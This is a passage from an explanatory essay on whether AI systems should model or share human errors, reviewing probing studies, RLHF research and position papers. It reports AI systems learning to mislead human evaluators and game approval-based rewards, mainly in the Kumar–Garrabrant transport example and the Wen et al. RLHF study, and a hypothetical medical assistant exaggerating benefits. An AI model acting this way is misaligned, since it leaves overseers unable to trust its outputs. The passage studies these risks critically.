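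Other results count against the simplest version of the objection, that a probe only measures how likely the model is to produce a statement in the current context. Mallen and colleagues trained models to give Bob's wrong answers whenever his name appeared, but probes on the middle layers still mostly tracked the right ones. A prompt that describes Darwin makes the model likely to assert what Darwin believed, but it hardly changed the probe's output. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods that a character would accept from those he would reject. Its direction in the network was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth probe wasn't simply detecting what the character would say.

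A probe could still be tracking how plausible a statement is regardless of context, rather than what the model believes. The correct sum appears in text more often than Bob's answer, and modern physics appears more often than ether theory. To separate the two explanations, researchers need statements that are false but widely believed, and evidence that the model represents them as false.

A second limitation is that a probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. In their harder test, Mallen and colleagues found that several kinds of probe recovered similar shares of the gap. They then changed activations along the directions the probes had found. The direction from one simple method, which takes the difference between the average activations for true and false items, affected the models' outputs far more than the others. Two probes can therefore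 be about equally accurate when only one has found something the model relies on. Even probes with random weights could sometimes separate true from false fairly well once the researchers had chosen which end of the scale to call true, so a probe's high accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of random probes.

Changing a representation and observing the effect gives stronger evidence, but it also requires the right cases. Zhu and colleagues showed that a certain direction affects answers about what Noor believes, but they didn't test whether it affects the model's own decisions. Bini and colleagues' forecasting task could supply suitable cases, such as a series for which the correct forecast is five above average but people might say eight. A researcher could look for a representation of each number in a model that has to order stock for a shop, then change them one at a time.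 If changing the "eight" alters only the model's prediction of what a human manager would order, it is part of the model's representation of people. If it alters the model's own order, the model is relying on the human error, even if a probe can still find the "five".

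## Whether AI systems should model human errors, share them, or neither

Modeling an error without sharing it has looked like the right goal in every case so far. But some researchers argue that a system is safer if it knows little about people, and others report benefits from making systems more like people.

### The case for knowing less about people

A system that can predict where people go wrong can also predict which false claims they will accept. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more work on powerful AI systems that don't model people at all.

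They imagine asking an AI system to design public transport for a new city. The developers first try it on invented cities, and people check whether the plans look good. Suppose that half of the plans are sound, and that people approve 90% of the sound plans and 10% of the flawed ones (these figures are invented). An approved plan is then sound with probability 0.9. But if the system has learned what people look for, it may make its flawed plans so convincing that people approve 80% of them. The probability then falls to 0.53, so approval is almost no evidence that a plan is sound.

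Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exams, which makes her score a worse measure of how well she knows the subject. They concede that a system without a model of people could also fool its auditors, because developers who keep adjusting a system until its plans look good will sometimes stop at a flawed plan. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because developers adjust the system far less often than the system compares possible plans.

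They also worry that bugs could do more harm in systems that model humans. If developers accidentally reverse the sign of its objective, a system that solves abstract puzzles will solve them badly, but one that represents human preferences in detail may work against those preferences. A small mistake might also turn a system that predicts people's reactions into one that manipulates them.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these arguments decisive. Even a transport plan requires some knowledge of passengers, and it is unclear how to tell a system what people want if it has no model of them. Their proposal suits a program like Stockfish, which needs only the rules of chess, but it is much harder to apply to language models, which learn from text people wrote.

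### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people are likely to approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's errors more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

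The training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. On programming tasks that the model failed both before and after training, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this result to bugs. The software that scored the answers had no access to the stories, so it could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded. The model received only the start of each story, which in nearly nine out of ten cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. When the three researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy to over 70%. The original team defended the setup as realistic, because evaluators with little time can't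 check long texts either.

The critics reran only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators. Their result still weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The original experiment is better evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth.

The programming experiment shows how knowledge of human error can enter the training. In a pilot study, evaluators tried an average of only 2.4 simple tests on each program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the task. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. It was a fairly good model of how people check programs, including what they miss. A model trained to maximize it had no reason to avoid faults that evaluators would overlook. (The software also cut off about a third of the task descriptions,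 which may have contributed to the result.)

The trained model didn't need a model of humans to do this, since it only had to repeat whatever had earned a reward. Keeping knowledge of people out of the network would therefore not have prevented the problem. Developers could also have used knowledge about evaluators to improve the training, by adding tests for the faults that people usually miss.

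### Predicting how people will read an answer

Accurate information can lead someone to a worse decision if its wording is misleading. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, call this rhetorical misalignment. They gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training. After answering each question, participants read an analysis by one of eight language models and could change their answer.

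The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in some trials, at an average rate of 2.81% across the eight models. The rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4% for GPT-5.1, and 6.6% for a small model based on Llama.

Participants' explanations suggested that some had deferred to the AI as an authority or given too much weight to a detail it emphasized. One participant had correctly relied on a patient's report of good hearing, but changed the answer after reading that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

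These explanations are weak evidence that wording caused the errors. The analyses differed in content as well as wording, and the models' own answers were wrong in 35% of trials. There was also no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without seeing an analysis. The 2.81% therefore includes harmful changes of every kind.

Cheng and colleagues define the loss from misleading wording as the difference between what a perfectly rational reader would gain from the information and what the actual reader gains. Suppose a treatment works 70% of the time, success is worth 10, failure is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. A rational physician would use the treatment, for an expected gain of 4. If the wording emphasizes failures and leads her to think the treatment works only 45% of the time, she will decline it and lose that gain.

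To choose better wording, a system has to predict how she will read each version. A system without a model of people can't do this, so it might mislead her by accident even though its own estimate is right. Similarly, the robot without a model of the woman's errors couldn't work out which plank she needed.

A system that aims to sell the treatment could use the same predictions to find wording that makes her overestimate it. Modeling human error is therefore not harmful in itself, because the harm depends on the system's aim as well as its knowledge. This doesn't answer the argument about bugs, since a better human model can make the consequences worse if developers get the aim wrong.

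### Systems that see as people do

AI systems may also benefit from sharing some human regularities. Human-like representations help a network learn from few examples and cope with unusual pictures, and they may make a system easier to predict and correct. If a household robot groups objects as its owner does, she can correct it once and expect it to apply the correction to the objects she has in mind. If its camera fails in fog as her eyes do, she knows when to take over. She can't anticipate the error when a network mistakes a meaningless pattern for a dog, because she wouldn't make that mistake herself.

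These advantages come from shared categories and from limitations that people know they have. Shared biases are less useful for prediction because people often don't foresee their own biases, as with the office lottery tickets.

Shared errors also make a system less useful as a check on people. Suppose that a person and a system each miss a fraction p of the faults in a set of programs and never raise false alarms. If κ is their error consistency, measured on the faulty programs, the fraction that gets past both of them is

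p² + κp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the chance that both miss a fault is 1% if their errors are unrelated and 10% if they miss the same faults. If κ is 0.33, about the level Geirhos and colleagues found between two people classifying pictures, the chance is 4%. A system that models her errors without sharing them could get this below 1% by looking hardest for the faults she is likely to miss.

### A human distortion in the training process

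*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reports that training methods work better when they reflect the way people distort probabilities. The distortion affects how much influence different outputs have during training, so the finding doesn't show that AI systems should have the human bias themselves.

The idea comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People tend to give extreme outcomes too much weight and ordinary ones too little. For gains, a common formula takes the probability a of doing at least as well as a given outcome and replaces it with

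Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, there is no distortion, but for most people γ is lower. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 0.2 and $50 with probability 0.6. With γ = 0.61, the 0.2 chance of winning $100 counts as 0.26. The 0.8 chance of winning at least $50 counts as 0.61, which leaves only 0.35 for winning exactly $50.

In *Humanline*, the outcomes are a language model's outputs instead of sums of money. The size of an outcome is

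log(π_θ / π_ref)

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, and π_ref is the probability that a reference copy of the model gives to it. Liu and colleagues argue that training should draw outputs in the proportions that people would perceive. They prove that clipping, which developers introduced to keep training stable, is a special case of a procedure that imitates this distortion.

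Clipping limits the ratio π_θ/π_ref for each word or part of a word. The new method usually keeps this ratio between 0.22 and 4.48. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the reference copy gives it 0.1, the ratio is 5, which is above the limit, so the word adds nothing of its own to that update. The method also updates the reference copy regularly during training.

Models usually learn to follow instructions better from answers they generate during training than from a fixed collection, but generating new answers is slow. In these experiments, models trained on their own answers won comparisons with a strong model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on the fixed collection. The new method closed this gap using the fixed collection. In mathematics, it matched the standard method's accuracy of 59.3% while generating new answers 1/64 as often.

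None of this shows that the trained model estimates a 20% chance as 26%. A teacher can spend extra time on rare words without convincing her students that the words are common. Liu and colleagues didn't test the models' own probability estimates, so the experiments can't rule out that training changed them. The training also doesn't require the model to predict how people judge a gamble, so it isn't evidence that the model models people better.

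It is also uncertain whether the resemblance to human perception explains the improvement. The researchers assumed, without measuring anyone's perceptions, that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs the way they distort the probabilities of monetary gains. *KTO* (2024), an earlier paper by Ethayarajh and others, left this distortion out because people don't see all of a model's possible outputs and their probabilities. Most of the gain in the new experiments came from updating the reference copy, which might help for reasons unrelated to human perception. *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, an article from Ethayarajh's business school, Chicago Booth, also describes prospect theory as only one possible explanation.

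### Copying people's flaws

Two position papers argue against training AI systems to behave as people do. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, distinguish empirical alignment, which takes observed human behavior as its target, from prescriptive alignment, which starts from stated principles. They mainly object to using empirical alignment before a system's release, because the biases it introduces are then hard to separate from everything else the system has learned.

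One of their premises is that the people who supply the data are often unrepresentative, and collecting more of the same data doesn't correct this. Another is that AI systems change the people they learn from, for example when a model's earlier answers influence how someone judges its later ones. They also point out that people violate principles they accept. Someone might prefer a café to a noodle shop, the noodle shop to a doughnut shop, and the doughnut shop to the café, while agreeing that preferences shouldn't run in a circle.

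They recommend a method that prevents such circles. Once she says she prefers the café to the noodle shop and the noodle shop to the doughnut shop, the system concludes that she prefers the café to the doughnut shop and doesn't ask. This makes her recorded preferences consistent, but they depend on the order of the questions. If the system had left out the question about the café and the noodle shop, it would have concluded that she prefers the noodle shop to the café. The principle shows that her answers conflict, but not which one is mistaken.

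The paper also compares two methods of generating text from GPT-2 XL, an old language model. One method's text was statistically closer to human writing, but evaluators found the other's more coherent, by 66% to 34%. The text that most closely imitates human writing is therefore not always the text people prefer. But the comparison relies on people's judgments of which text is better, so it doesn't support ignoring those judgments.

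The paper's definition of empirical alignment is broad enough to include training a human model such as Maia, because Maia is trained to predict the moves people made. However, the paper mainly criticizes systems that reproduce people's confusion instead of serving their interests. Maia doesn't do this when it only predicts a player's moves and Stockfish evaluates them. To serve the interests of someone whose choices conflict, a system also needs some model of that person's errors. The paper's premise about unrepresentative data does apply to human models, since a model trained on one group may mispredict another.

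Rodemann and colleagues also discuss the more extreme view that any alignment pulls a system's representations toward human ones and may prevent it from discovering things people don't know. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and became stronger than a version that had learned from them. The researchers don't conclude that developers should give up alignment, since doing so would risk losing control of AI systems. The concern about discovery is most relevant to retraining a shared encoder, because a separate map for predicting people leaves the original representation available.

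Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to training AI systems on people's approval. They argue that people have systematic misconceptions, such as underestimating the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, and reward agreement more than correction. A system trained on their approval will therefore repeat their misconceptions, even though people say they want accurate answers. Kazeev and Phan propose making competence the objective, with accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how a system may pursue it. Within those limits, systems could adapt to different cultures and values.

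This proposal also requires modeling people. If someone asks whether a contract is enforceable, the system may have to guess which country's law she means. Kazeev and Phan also want systems to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences, which is close to the aim of reward inference. They object to systems that adopt people's misconceptions, but their argument doesn't apply to systems that represent those misconceptions in order to correct them.

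Kazeev and Phan also identify a danger in systems that model people well and pursue a good goal. If developers reward a medical assistant for improving patients' health, it may learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it. They therefore make honesty a limit that no benefit can override. Their definition forbids a system from saying anything that its own probabilities indicate is false, so checking for violations requires a way to find those probabilities.

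The limits leave some questions about human error open. Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge advice by its results rather than by the user's approval, but they say the user's goal determines which results count. An assistant that gives a loss-averse woman honest and accurate advice would still have to work out whether she wants to have the most money or to avoid losses.
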